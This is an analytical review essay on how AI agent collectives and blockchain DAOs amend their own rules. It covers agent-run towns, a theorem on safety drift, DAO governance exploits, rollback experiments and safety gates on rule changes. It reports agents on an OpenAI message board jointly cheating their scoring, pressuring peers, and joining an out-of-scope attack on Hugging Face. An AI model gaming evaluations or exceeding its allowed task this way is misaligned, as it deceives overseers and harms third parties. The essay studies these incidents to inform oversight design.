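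The mixed town's amendment threshold stayed at 70% of all agents, but its effect changed as agents died. With ten agents, seven votes were enough, so any three agents could be outvoted. With three left, two votes made only 67%, so amendments had to be unanimous. This assumes that "all agents" in the constitution means living ones; if the dead counted, nothing could pass. With a fourth member, three votes would be 75% and no single agent would have a veto. The town did vote to create a new member, Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented. The agents wrote a welcome letter and a welcome protocol, but Lux never appeared. Flora also announced that an article was active although the town had rejected it. The official record, the software and the agents' beliefs about the rules can evidently differ, and someone who reads only the constitution would not notice.

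Akkil and colleagues' evidence for normative drift has a weakness besides sample size, because Grok's agents had a different mix of jobs in each town. Grok agents broke rules a tenth as often in the mixed town as in the all-Grok town, which the researchers attribute to better-behaved neighbours. But in the mixed town Grok ran only three characters: a scientist, a designer of new capabilities and an intelligence specialist. Gemini ran Flora and Anchor, a "conflict mediator" whose role is to manufacture conflict. Flora and Anchor were among the first to fight in the all-Grok town, so part of the difference in rule-breaking may come from the jobs. Comparing the same character across towns, as the researchers did with Kade, avoids this problem.

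All six researchers work for Emergence AI, the company that built the platform. They chose the measures, assigned the outcome labels and selected which run to report, though they have released the prompts and logs. They ran each configuration several times and found the same broad pattern each time, but they don't report the number of runs or the spread of the results. Readers therefore can't tell how often a Claude town would pass 32 articles, or whether the difference between 15 articles in the mixed town and 12 in the Gemini town is more than chance. The two towns that added no articles had little time to do so before they died out. Akkil and colleagues count new articles but do not report whether any town changed the 70% rule itself, so the study provides little evidence about self-amendment in the strict sense.

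### The argument that closed societies must become unsafe

If drift were inevitable, the differences between these towns would matter less, because all of them would eventually go wrong. *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, named after a social network for AI agents, gives a six-step argument for something close to inevitability.

1. An agent is a probability distribution over texts. Let *P*ₜ be the distribution from which the society draws its training texts in round *t*.
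2. There is an ideal distribution *π*\*, which gives each text the weight it should have by human standards of safety. Nearly all of that weight falls on a set of safe texts. A society is less safe the larger the divergence *D*(*π*\* ‖ *P*ₜ) = Σ *π*\*(*z*) log [*π*\*(*z*)/*P*ₜ(*z*)], summed over all texts *z*.
3. In each round, the agents draw a finite sample of texts from *P*ₜ, which they may filter by their own criteria, and every agent retrains on that sample alone.
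4. The society is isolated. Once its current state Θₜ is known, *π*\* has no further influence on its next state Θₜ₊₁.
5. So all its information about *π*\* came with its first state, and that information can never grow: *I*(*π*\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*π*\*; Θₜ).
6. Texts missing from a sample get no reinforcement. Parts of the safe set fade from view, and the share of safe output falls.

Step 5 follows from step 4 by a standard theorem, the data processing inequality. Processing cannot add information, just as a photocopy of a photocopy cannot contain more detail than the first copy. But the amount of information can stay constant, as it does in a society that stops changing.

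A society can also obey a standard better while its behaviour reveals less about that standard. Suppose that the true standard forbids either lying or stealing, with equal probability, and that a society always does whichever one is forbidden. Its behaviour reveals exactly what the standard forbids, but the society is always unsafe. If it then gives up both lying and stealing, it becomes always safe, and its behaviour no longer reveals anything about the standard.

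The conclusion therefore depends on step 6. Finite samples do lose rare texts. If one text in 1,000 is a refusal of a dangerous request, a sample of 1,000 texts has about a 37% chance of containing no such refusal. But samples lose rare harmful texts just as easily. If agents fit their samples exactly and do not filter them, the expected share of safe texts stays the same from one round to the next. After enough rounds, such a society would repeat one text forever, and the chance that this text is safe would equal the original share of safe texts.

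By the measure in step 2, however, a society that repeated one safe sentence forever would be infinitely unsafe, because it gives zero probability to all other safe texts. The measure counts loss of variety as loss of safety. Loss of variety is a real problem for a self-training society, but most people who worry about safety are worried about harmful output. The inequality does not prove that harmful output grows. That would require evidence that the agents' filter or retraining favours it, which may well happen, as with the customer service agent that learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

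The theorem's assumption of isolation is hard to meet. The agents of Emergence World read live news and search the internet, and neither they nor Vaid's agents retrain their models. The paper describes Moltbook as an open-ended community. The researchers saw agents there agree on false claims, lead one another past safety limits over long conversations, and fall into repetitive loops. These observations are useful warnings about agent communities, but they cannot confirm a theorem about closed ones. The researchers also report declining safety in a small closed society, which is closer to the theorem's conditions.

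A fully isolated society can keep its information about the standard if one member is a frozen copy of the original, safety-trained model that checks every sample before the others learn from it. No outside information enters, so step 4 still holds, but the society's information about *π*\* can never fall below what the frozen copy contains. This arrangement breaks only the requirement in step 3 that every agent retrains. The frozen copy might still misjudge situations that its training never covered, so it would not guarantee safety. However, the example suggests that the risk comes less from isolation than from allowing every part of the society to change.

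### A message board with its own rules

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a place to leave one another messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they built there. Two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they worked together on ways to cheat the scoring. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The message board is an unusually detailed case of agents making rules without a constitution, a vote or permission.

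A hierarchy appeared within a day. The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible. Ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and the founder handed over its notes. The newcomer became the main coordinator. It sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July but about 5% by 11 July, when others had taken over much of the coordination. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. A large budget and inherited notes seem to have been enough to make it the leader, whereas leadership under competition in AGORA depended on a score. OpenAI had set the budgets, so it unintentionally influenced who would lead.

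The coordinator also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would teach the others something. Some recruiters applied heavy pressure, for instance by arguing that an agent had no score left to lose and should honour its commitment. Agents with identical tasks formed teams, and during the attack agents specialised in separate "lanes".

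The board's practices spread by imitation, as the letters in the naming game did, but the practices were useful in themselves. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox, but it never received a message. About five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea because the main list of messages had become too long. It then tried to write to another agent's mailbox, which did not exist yet. About eight hours later a third agent set up a mailbox, and within minutes a fourth copied the idea. The fourth agent's mailbox eventually held 124 entries. By 13 July, 19,504 messages had used mailboxes.

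Some conventions governed who could act. An agent could be the "owner" of a shared resource, and others could post HOLD, STOP or VETO. In one case, a shared file that only its owner was supposed to write disappeared, and the owner did not answer. A teammate with a backup hesitated to break the single-writer rule, so it looked for a precedent and found that another agent had once waited a while before stepping in. The teammate announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate for taking over and posted that it was holding its own writes and monitoring. This resembles Artikis's protocol, where a supported proposal takes effect if nobody objects, but here the agents worked out the procedure from earlier practice.

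Such a procedure works only if it allows enough time for objections. Another agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Agents also complained that others ignored their holds. These rules depended entirely on agents' willingness to follow them.

On 13 July the agents changed what counted as a valid approval. One agent had mistakenly posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. A coordinating agent then announced that future approvals would need a cryptographic signature, which proves that a message comes from the holder of a particular key. In the minimal model, this changed *a*, and a single agent did it by announcement. Whether it became a rule depended on the other agents accepting it, as Hart would have expected. At least 19 agents published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. Several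 checked the signatures they received, but one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

The practices also survived the loss of the agents that led the board. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running simultaneously, for reasons METR could not establish. The attack's eleven most important coordinators were all gone by then or soon after, and activity fell sharply. Yet a new coordinator introduced the signature rule a day later, and a later wave of agents adopted signing as soon as they found the board. Removing the leaders of such a group may therefore leave its customs in place, as long as new arrivals can still read the messages.

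Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% joined the attack, many after noting that it was outside their task. This looks like the contagion in Vaid's experiments, but there was no comparison group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strongly the behavior spread, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Redwood Research suggests another cause, which is that training models to work as subagents, which take instructions from other agents, may teach them to go along with peers in general. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope but that its task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". If the board mainly attracted agents that were already cheating, better tasks and scoring would help most, but a general habit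 of deferring to peers would have to change in training.

The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes, and METR warns that they may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. About 95% of the participants ran on a single internal research model, so other models might organise themselves differently or not at all. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

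The investigation also shows roughly how much time and money it takes to interpret such a record. The board kept nearly everything the agents wrote to one another, a fuller record than most human organisations can give an investigator. Even so, three people needed six days on site and about $400,000 worth of computing to make sense of less than a week of it, and they did so well after the rules on the board had affected the agents' behaviour.

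## Case reports from blockchain organisations that vote on their own code

The agents on OpenAI's message board could ignore a HOLD or a missing signature because no software enforced their rules. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, software carries out whatever the voters decide, whether that is paying somebody or replacing the code that counts votes. The software runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and check, and it contains the organisation's rules and often holds its money. People vote in proportion to the number of tokens they hold, and they can usually buy and sell these tokens.

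Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) have the longest record of voters amending software rules with real money at stake, though the voters are mostly people rather than AI agents. Gafni notes that DAOs uncommonly have separate rules for amendments, so whoever wins an ordinary vote can often change the voting rules too.

### Tezos

Voters on the Tezos blockchain can amend its code, including the amendment procedure itself. Tezos' *The Amendment (and Voting) Process* describes a procedure with five periods of about two weeks each. The voters are "delegates", whose voting power is the amount of tez, the blockchain's currency, that they own or that others have delegated to them. The software records this amount at the start of each period.

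| Period | What happens | What can stop the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Delegates submit proposals and support them | Low participation, or a tie for first place |
| Exploration | First vote | No quorum or no supermajority |
| Cooldown | Delegates study the proposal and developers test it | Nothing |
| Promotion | Second vote | No quorum or no supermajority |
| Adoption | Operators update their software | Nothing |

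In both votes, more than 80% of the yes and no votes must be yes. A "pass" ballot counts only towards the quorum, which adapts to past turnout. If *p* is the share of all tez that took part in the latest vote and *e* is a running average, then each vote changes *e* to 0.8*e* + 0.2*p*, and the quorum is

*Q* = 0.2 + 0.5*e*.

The formula is meant to let amendments continue when some delegates stop voting, but it fails if turnout stays below 40%. If turnout stays at *p*, the quorum settles at 0.2 + 0.5*p*, which is higher than *p* below that threshold. At 30% turnout, the quorum would settle at 35% and no amendment could pass, not even one to lower the quorum. With turnout just above 40%, delegates with about a third of all tez could pass anything.

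Tezos voters have changed their voting procedure more than once. Tezos' *History of amendments* reports that in 2019 the Brest A proposal got 0.35% of the votes in the proposal period and still advanced, because it had no competition. It then failed the vote that followed. Later that year, the Babylon amendment set a minimum of 5% for leaving the proposal period. The next proposal got 3.5% and fell short, but a revised version passed a few months later.

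Before the Edo amendment of February 2021, a new version took effect about sixty seconds after voting ended, according to Nomadic Labs' *Edo, the latest Tezos upgrade, is LIVE* (2021), and some users put off their preparations because they did not know whether it would pass. Edo added the adoption period after the vote. It also cut every period from eight "cycles" to five, which shortened the whole procedure from 32 cycles to 25 despite the extra wait.

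A cycle then lasted about 2.8 days. In 2025 another amendment cut it to one day for convenience. This would have shortened a five-cycle period from two weeks to five days, although no one had proposed a faster amendment procedure. The developers noticed and increased the number of cycles in the period. New Mexico's legislators had a similar problem when a limit on their sessions seemed to change a protected amendment procedure by implication.

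Tezos activated its 21st upgrade on 30 June 2026, and its *15x Bandwidth, Better Rollup Governance* (2026) reports no split in the network. This is good evidence that a self-amending system can run for years. But specialists have continued to draft the upgrades. Nomadic Labs, a development company, proposed the first upgrade and helped write the 21st.

### Beanstalk, April 2022

Beanstalk issued a token, the Bean, that was supposed to stay worth one dollar. People who deposited assets received votes. On 17 April 2022 an attacker used a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction, to get a temporary two-thirds majority. The attacker used that majority to enact a proposal that sent the deposits to their own wallet.

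Fortune (2022) put the loss from the attack on Beanstalk at $182 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts it at about $77 million, excluding Beanstalk's own tokens. The price of Bean, Beanstalk's stablecoin, fell to about 6.5 cents.

The eligibility step failed because the software counted votes as they stood at that instant, which let somebody with no lasting stake decide the outcome. The project's leads admitted this in a summary that The Paypers quotes. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* explains that a supermajority could use the emergency route only after 24 hours. Other members therefore had a day to read the proposal, but they could not see that it would win, because the attacker's votes did not exist until the last moment.

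The code review may also have failed. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the auditor, Omniscia, said the live code differed from the code it had checked, and that the developers disputed Omniscia's account.

The developers shut off voting and paused the system after the attacker had taken the money. They offered to let the attacker keep 10% in exchange for returning the rest. Beanstalk later set out to replace the $77 million by selling new debt, at 500% interest until the system restarted that August, according to Beanstalk's *Barn*.

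The new procedure counts votes from holdings at the time of the proposal, which prevents an attacker from using a flash loan to win a vote. It also relies on people to change the code after a vote. Nine signers hold keys to the system, and any five of them together can change it. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Community Multisig* (2022) instructs them to check that the code matches its description and then carry out the vote, unless they judge that an attack has corrupted the vote. The signers can replace one another without a vote. The project's pseudonymous founders, known as Publius, choose the other signers, who are anonymous even to one another.

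Beanstalk's *Disclosures* warns that nothing guarantees the signers will enact what voters decide. It calls the arrangement temporary, as the developers did in 2022. But it also mentions audits up to October 2024, so the arrangement had lasted more than two years by then.

### Tornado Cash, May 2023

Tornado Cash is a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency payments. In May 2023 its token holders approved a proposal that appeared to penalise cheating participants. According to Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?*, the proposal relied on code that could be replaced, and an attacker replaced it after the vote. Molly White reported in a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry that the attacker then had 1.2 million new votes, which was a majority.

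Review failed because voters had reviewed different code from what ran. In Rehm's fishery, a preview could omit a law's later effects, but the law's text stayed the same. Here, even a perfect reading on voting day could not have revealed the final code, only that part of the code could be replaced, which should have been reason enough to vote no.

Fortune (2023) reported that the attacker took more than $1 million, but the security company OpenZeppelin (2023) estimated the theft at about $750,000, with $275 million at risk.

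The members regained control because the attacker chose to return it, proposing to reverse most of the changes. The proposal passed with 517,000 votes for and none against, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023). The other members could not have won such a vote without the attacker's consent. The attacker's motive is unknown. The token had lost more than a third of its value after the takeover, and an attacker who still held many tokens may have wanted the price to recover.

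Reversing the changes restored the old rules, but those rules had let the bad proposal through. Tezos closes this gap by having delegates vote on a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the complete source code. Any later edit to the code changes the hash. But if delegates approve the hash of code that doesn't compile, activation fails and the whole chain gets stuck.

### Compound, July 2024

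At Compound, a lending service, the software worked as intended. A large token holder known as Humpy led a group called the Golden Boys, which wanted 5% of Compound's treasury placed in a fund the group had designed. Its first proposal, in May 2024, was cancelled. The second, in July, received about 119,000 votes for and 579,000 against, according to Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024).

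Nine days after the second proposal, the group made a third, which passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. It awarded the fund 499,000 tokens, worth about $24 million. Support had grown almost sixfold since the previous vote, while opposition had grown by about a tenth. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* reports complaints that a small group had bought large numbers of tokens on the open market to win the vote.

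Only 57 addresses voted, according to the trade blog Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. *Perils of current DAO governance* (2024) offers an explanation for such low turnout. Voting on a blockchain costs a fee, so a small holder who expects wealthy holders to decide the result saves money by not voting. Selling the vote earns the holder more than abstaining, and because votes become public, the buyer can check how the seller voted.

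If bought votes are legitimate, nothing failed at Compound, because the majority got its way. If they aren't, the rules on who could vote failed, and nobody independent of the winning side vetoed the result. The two sides settled instead. Two days after the vote, The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024) reported an agreement built around a new product for token holders. Tally lists the third proposal as cancelled, so the treasury kept its tokens. Another proposal would have let a committee cancel measures that had already passed.

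Voting power can also concentrate without anyone buying it to influence votes. In August 2026, a vote to slow the creation of new currency on the Solana blockchain needed two thirds and passed with 67%. According to Protos' *Kraken tips Solana’s razor-thin inflation vote*, it would have failed with about 63.9% if the stake held through one exchange, Kraken, had been voted against it.

### Delays, guardians and vetoes

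A delay before enactment gives people time to examine a change, but what they can do about it depends on whether the delay comes before or after the final vote. Tezos's cooldown comes before the second vote, so delegates who find a flaw can still vote no. The adoption period comes after that vote, when the result is final, so operators can only prepare for the change. In a DAO that holds deposits, a delay after the final vote might at least let people withdraw their money.

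Voting on code changes delays urgent fixes. Brest A would have fixed a security flaw, and under the current procedure even a fix that everybody wanted would take about ten weeks. Designers are therefore tempted to add a faster route for emergencies, but the attacker at Beanstalk used such a route.

A guardian is a person or group who can pause the system or cancel a change. Guardians can act within minutes, but they can also block a change that has won its vote fairly. How much this concentrates power depends on what else they can do. Beanstalk's signers can rewrite the system, so five corrupt signers could steal everything in it. A guardian who can only cancel changes cannot steal, but could keep that power indefinitely by cancelling every proposal to remove it, unless the power expires on a fixed date or doesn't cover removal proposals.

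The table shows which safeguards would have helped in each of the three cases.

| Safeguard | Beanstalk | Tornado Cash | Compound | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count votes from an earlier date | Yes | No | Probably not | New members wait; people who have left may still vote |
| Vote on a fingerprint of all the code | No | Yes | No | Every correction needs a new vote |
| Delay plus an outside veto | Yes, if the guardian understood the proposal | Yes, if the guardian checked the code again before it ran | Yes | Slower changes; power for the guardian |

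The last row covers the most cases but depends on a competent person paying attention. Beanstalk later added an automated monitoring service, Hypernative, which can switch off most of the system's functions. *Disclosures* warns that Hypernative might do so when nothing is wrong.

### What carries over to AI collectives

As far as these accounts show, people cast or directed the votes, so the cases are evidence about the mechanisms but not about how AI agents would use them. The mechanisms apply well to agent collectives, which also need to settle who can vote and when, whether the approved code is the code that runs, and who can stop a change between approval and execution.

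Votes are harder to protect when agents can be copied. Tezos weighs votes by tez, so a delegate gains nothing by splitting its holdings among a hundred accounts. A collective with one vote per agent lacks this protection. Anyone able to start new agents could create a hundred copies before a vote and delete them afterwards, much as Beanstalk's attacker borrowed votes with a flash loan. Limiting the vote to agents that existed on an earlier date would exclude only copies made after that date. An attacker could make the copies earlier and keep them idle for weeks at little cost, whereas a flash loan has to be repaid within one transaction.

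A designer could tie votes to something scarce, such as computing budget, but then the richest participant could do what Humpy did. Giving each person or company that runs agents a single vote would prevent anyone from gaining votes by spending more or running more agents, as long as someone can verify who runs each agent.

Low turnout may be much less of a problem for agent collectives than for blockchain organisations, because an operator can have every agent read and vote on every proposal for very little money. But high turnout among copies of one model is weak evidence of scrutiny, because they may all overlook the same flaw. Agents also usually can't sell their holdings and leave, as token holders can, and they usually have no token whose price falls after a bad decision.

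The largest difference between blockchain organisations and agent collectives is speed. Tezos has made 21 upgrades in about seven years, while the Claude town in Emergence World ratified twelve measures in its first simulated day. If agents kept up that pace in real time and each measure waited two weeks for human review, 168 measures would be in the queue at once, many of them written for rules that earlier ones were about to change. Tezos avoids a queue by taking one proposal at a time through the whole procedure, which allows only about five amendments a year. Agents could instead combine their proposals into one revised rulebook every two weeks. Reviewers would then compare a single text with the last one they approved, but a bad rule would stay in force until the next revision.

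## Tests of technical limits on rule change

A queue of 168 measures is a problem only if people have to read them all, and software can do part of the work. It can reject changes that break preset conditions, test changes before adoption, cap how much can change at once, and keep old versions so that changes can be reversed. The Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol combines several of these limits, and de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested it with one amendment.

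### One amendment under fixed invariants

Let Πᵥ be version *v* of the procedure by which the six evaluators accept or reject proposals. The evaluators suggest edits, and the system combines these into a candidate, Π′. An invariant check, Inv, returns 1 if the candidate satisfies every invariant and 0 if it does not. Then:

Πᵥ₊₁ = Π′ if Inv(Π′) = 1, and Πᵥ otherwise.

Every version must pass the same check. If the first version satisfies the invariants and the check is always accurate, all later versions satisfy them too.

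A procedure must end in finite time, leave an audit trail, and never accept a proposal that fails certain hard technical requirements. Every change to the procedure must be reversible and approved by at least four of the six evaluators. Each revision must include a record of the reason for it, the numbers it changes, and its expected effect, and the old version stays available in case results get worse. In the minimal model's terms, the evaluators amend part of *r*, while the researchers fix *a*, which here consists of the four-vote threshold and the invariant check.

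The six proposals were designs for letting networked computers agree even if nearly a third of them fail or send false information. Three evaluators ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, and each judged the proposals on one criterion, such as proof quality, cost or simplicity. The researchers ran each procedure once on the same proposals.

| Procedure | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|
| Unanimity, with a veto for every evaluator | 0 of 6 |
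| Average score of at least 0.6 | 6 of 6 |
| The agents' own procedure | 2 of 6 |
| The same procedure after one amendment | 3 of 6 |

The agents' own procedure first rejects any proposal that another proposal matches or beats in every evaluator's scores. It also rejects a proposal if any evaluator scores it too far below that evaluator's favourite. The remaining proposals go through a limited number of rounds, and the support they need gradually falls. A proposal passes once it has enough support and no concrete technical objection remains. The amendment kept this structure but adjusted its numbers, and five of the six evaluators approved it.

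The run doesn't show whether accepting three proposals instead of two improved the decisions, because all six had met the hard requirements beforehand and nobody established which of them deserved acceptance. The amendment introduced a mistake if only the first two did, and plain averaging was best if all six did. The researchers had also asked the agents for a procedure that accepted more than unanimity did, so the number of acceptances partly measured how well the agents followed instructions. Nor could the run test whether the invariant prevented the acceptance of a proposal that failed the hard requirements, since there was none in the set and a procedure that accepted everything would have passed.

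A single amendment also does not show where a series of amendments would lead. Later ones might alternate between two settings or loosen the limits until they no longer block anything. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz checked the invariants by inspection, not with machine-checked proofs, and did not test what an evaluator could do by manipulating the process.

### What a rollback leaves behind

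Keeping the old version helps only if restoring it also restores the old behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides an agent into five layers: its original training, its later safety training, its written description of itself, its memory, and any changes to the model's weights during use. Reviewers can compare two self-descriptions line by line. They can read memories but can't easily tell how strongly these will affect later decisions, and they can detect weight changes only through the agent's behaviour.

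The layers also affect one another. A new self-description changes what an agent does, which changes what it remembers. Reversing the edit may achieve less the longer people wait, which Tallam calls the ratchet problem.

In Tallam's main experiment, an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini started with a description with instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. An edited version had instructions to be decisive and keep caveats to a minimum. The agent built up memories under this version before Tallam restored the original. A second model scored the agent's advice on a scale of 1 to 7.

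| Condition | Strength of the decisive style | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The share of the shift that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The experiment tested one agent on five tasks, such as deciding whether to approve a suspicious payment. The share of the shift that remained depends on the measure, since the same calculation gives about 65% for the agent's bias towards action and 94% for its loss of thoroughness. The edited agent had also reached the top of the scale, so the true shift may have been larger than measured, and the remaining share smaller.

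A bigger problem is that, while the agent was building up its memories, users told it they valued speed over completeness and asked it to remember this. An agent that had kept its original description might also have become brisker after the same requests. Tallam did not test such an agent, so some or all of the 68% may come from the users' wishes rather than the repealed description.

Tallam later ran a pilot with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, measuring how far each answer differed from the original agent's. The ratios ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. Tallam warns that the pilot cannot separate the effect of leftover memories from a general effect of adding text to the prompt, because no condition both restored the description and cleared the memory. The general effect is more likely, because the "memories" were 50 technical questions and answers that did not come from the tested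 agents and so could not carry any trace of the edited description. The pilot shows that unrelated material in memory can change an agent's answers, but it is not evidence that a repealed instruction continues to affect an agent.

*CrystalMem* (2026) gives separate evidence that restoring a setting may not fully restore an agent. After the researchers cut agents' memory budget to a quarter and then restored it, four existing memory systems regained only 71% to 89% of their earlier capability. The experiment measured lost ability and did not involve old rules.

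### When a whole collective remembers

The effect of restoring a collective's earlier rule depends largely on who carries it out. If software counts the votes, a restored four-vote threshold applies at once, even if the agents remember a different one, though their memories may still influence how they vote. If the rule is only a sentence that agents read, they may keep following the version they remember.

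Members also learn from one another, so an agent that has lost its memory of the old rule could pick it up again from the others, much as new arrivals on OpenAI's message board adopted the signing rule. Resetting members one at a time might therefore achieve little. But a group can also outvote members that still follow the old rule. If five agents each independently have a 70% chance of voting as the repealed rule required, a majority will do so 84% of the time. If each agent's chance is 30%, that falls to 16%. A group can thus retain more or less of an old rule than its members do, and Tallam's 68% isn't enough to work out which. That figure is also a share of a change in a score, not the chance that an agent obeys the old rule.

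Clearing everyone's memory also has a drawback. If the agents forget the damage the rule did, the same circumstances that led them to pass it may lead them to pass it again. It might be better to leave them a note that the rule no longer applies, with the reason it failed.

A proper experiment would compare four kinds of group. The first would never have had the rule. The second would have it repealed and keep its memories, and the third would have it repealed and lose them. The fourth would never have had the rule but would carry an equal amount of unrelated memory, to measure the effect of the amount of memory alone, which confounds the results of Tallam's pilot.

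Rollback can also restore permissions that a collective has since withdrawn. For example, if the collective ended a member's access to the treasury after saving the old version, restoring that version could give the access back. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) lists the reissue of old permissions among the main safety failures to count. Because rollback cannot undo every effect, *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends spending or physical limits for actions with serious consequences.

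### Four limits compared

Rollback is unreliable, so it matters more which changes a collective adopts. Each of the main limits on adoption misses a particular kind of problem.

| Limit | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed invariants | Any version that breaks a stated condition, even after many amendments | Harm that no condition describes |
| Tests before adoption | Changes that do clear damage in the tests | Damage outside the tests, and small losses that add up |
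| Limits on size or rate | Sudden rewrites, and changes too fast to review | Short edits with large effects, and slow drift |
| Human approval | Harm that nobody thought to write a condition or test for | Effects that reviewers can't see, and habits that nobody submits |

### Fixed invariants

An invariant check has to examine the complete new rules, because two edits that are harmless separately can be harmful together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A standing rule lets members of a group use the bank accounts an agent has on file. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds an account to the file. Neither update is harmful alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

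Zhang and colleagues looked for updates that were safe separately but unsafe together in an agent whose memory, prompts, skills and tools all evolved. Pairs of individually safe updates were unsafe together in 22 of 157 cases on one benchmark, 2 of 11 on another, and 19 of 1,243 on a third. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together although every pair within them was safe.

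Checking every combination becomes impractical as the number of stored items grows. Three components with *n* items each have 3*n*² + *n*³ combinations across components, which is 1,300 when *n* is 10 and more than a million when *n* is 100. Zhang and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks a combination when an action is about to use it. This cut the failure rate to at most 1.27%, and the monitor had to check only 20% to 34% of actions. The software in Rehm's fishery also enforces its invariants during use.

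One objection to invariants is that an unchangeable rule may be wrong. If the operators of the public goods game had made full contribution an invariant, the agents would have lost a quarter of their contributions every round once the multiplier fell to 0.75, with no way to stop within the rules. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a specification for a self-amending blockchain, leaves open whether making rules about rule changes harder to alter creates useful stability or harmful rigidity.

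*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats limits on rule change as a matter of degree. Designers decide which rules belong at which level and how hard each level should be to amend. The paper acknowledges that a constitution is subject to the errors of whatever program enforces it, but argues that an imperfect check between a decision and an action is much better than none.

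People outside the collective can keep the power to amend an invariant, a rule that the agents cannot change. They can then correct mistakes in it, but they can also make new ones. The best candidates for invariants are therefore rules that keep correction possible, such as a ban on switching off the log or locking out the operator. A bad contribution level or spending cap can be repaired if it stays amendable. Operators can expect to notice an invariant that is too strict sooner than one that is too weak, because the strict one keeps blocking changes that people want.

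### Tests before adoption

AGORA's gate keeps a revision unless it does clearly worse. A stricter gate would demand evidence that the revision does better, and would limit the risk of error over the whole series of changes. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, do this with an error budget. Let *δ* be the acceptable chance of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement. The *k*th test may then wrongly accept such a change with probability at most

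*α*ₖ = *δ*/[*k*(*k* + 1)].

These error probabilities never add up to more than *δ*. If *δ* is 5%, the first test has at most a 2.5% chance of error and the tenth at most 0.045%.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 series of 40 proposed changes to one setting of a numerical method. A quick screening on eight sampled tasks accepted at least one change that had no benefit in 76.5% of the series. Adding a confirmation test under the error budget reduced this to zero but took about 8.9 times as many evaluations. The final success rate rose only from 75.8% to 77.7%. Testing every change at the ordinary 5% significance level also produced no errors and took slightly fewer evaluations, so the budget had no advantage here. In other simulations, the budget reduced the share of series with errors from 3–4% to about 0.2%, but it also rejected more useful changes.

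Under certain conditions, a gate that keeps requiring stronger evidence must eventually stop accepting changes, whether or not the rules have become good.

The guarantee also requires a fixed standard of improvement and an evaluator that the changes cannot alter. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on this gate and acknowledges that its guarantee is unproved once an agent's edits change the data and tests used to judge it. Sengupta left the gate for such edits out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run.

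*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test over many amendments. In 16 runs, single agents proposed 2,306 rules for their own future behaviour, and an outside gate kept 1,244. Where possible, the gate replayed up to three past failures and two sessions containing behaviour that had worked. A new rule had to raise the score it targeted by at least 0.05 in one of the failures without lowering any measured score by 0.05 or more.

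Replays led to 383 of the rejections. In 211 of these (55%), the rule had fixed the problem that prompted it but damaged something that used to work. A gate that tested only the original problem would have accepted all 211. On one benchmark, replay was impossible, so the gate checked only whether the failure became less common over the next three sessions, and it rejected no rules.

Rules that pass the gate one at a time can still do harm as they accumulate. In one run, the modified agent's average score started 0.017 above an unmodified agent's and ended 0.016 below it, while the number of rules grew from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed the gate. A second check replayed saved cases under the whole set of rules, but it missed the decline because it covered only past failures and reacted only when the score in a single case fell by at least 0.05. This loss was small and spread over many tasks.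 Tayebati and colleagues can't tell whether the rules conflicted or there were too many for the agent to use well. The decline was not typical, since three of the five runs with detailed records showed an upward trend. The experiment also did not test a collective, where rules could interact through the different agents that follow them.

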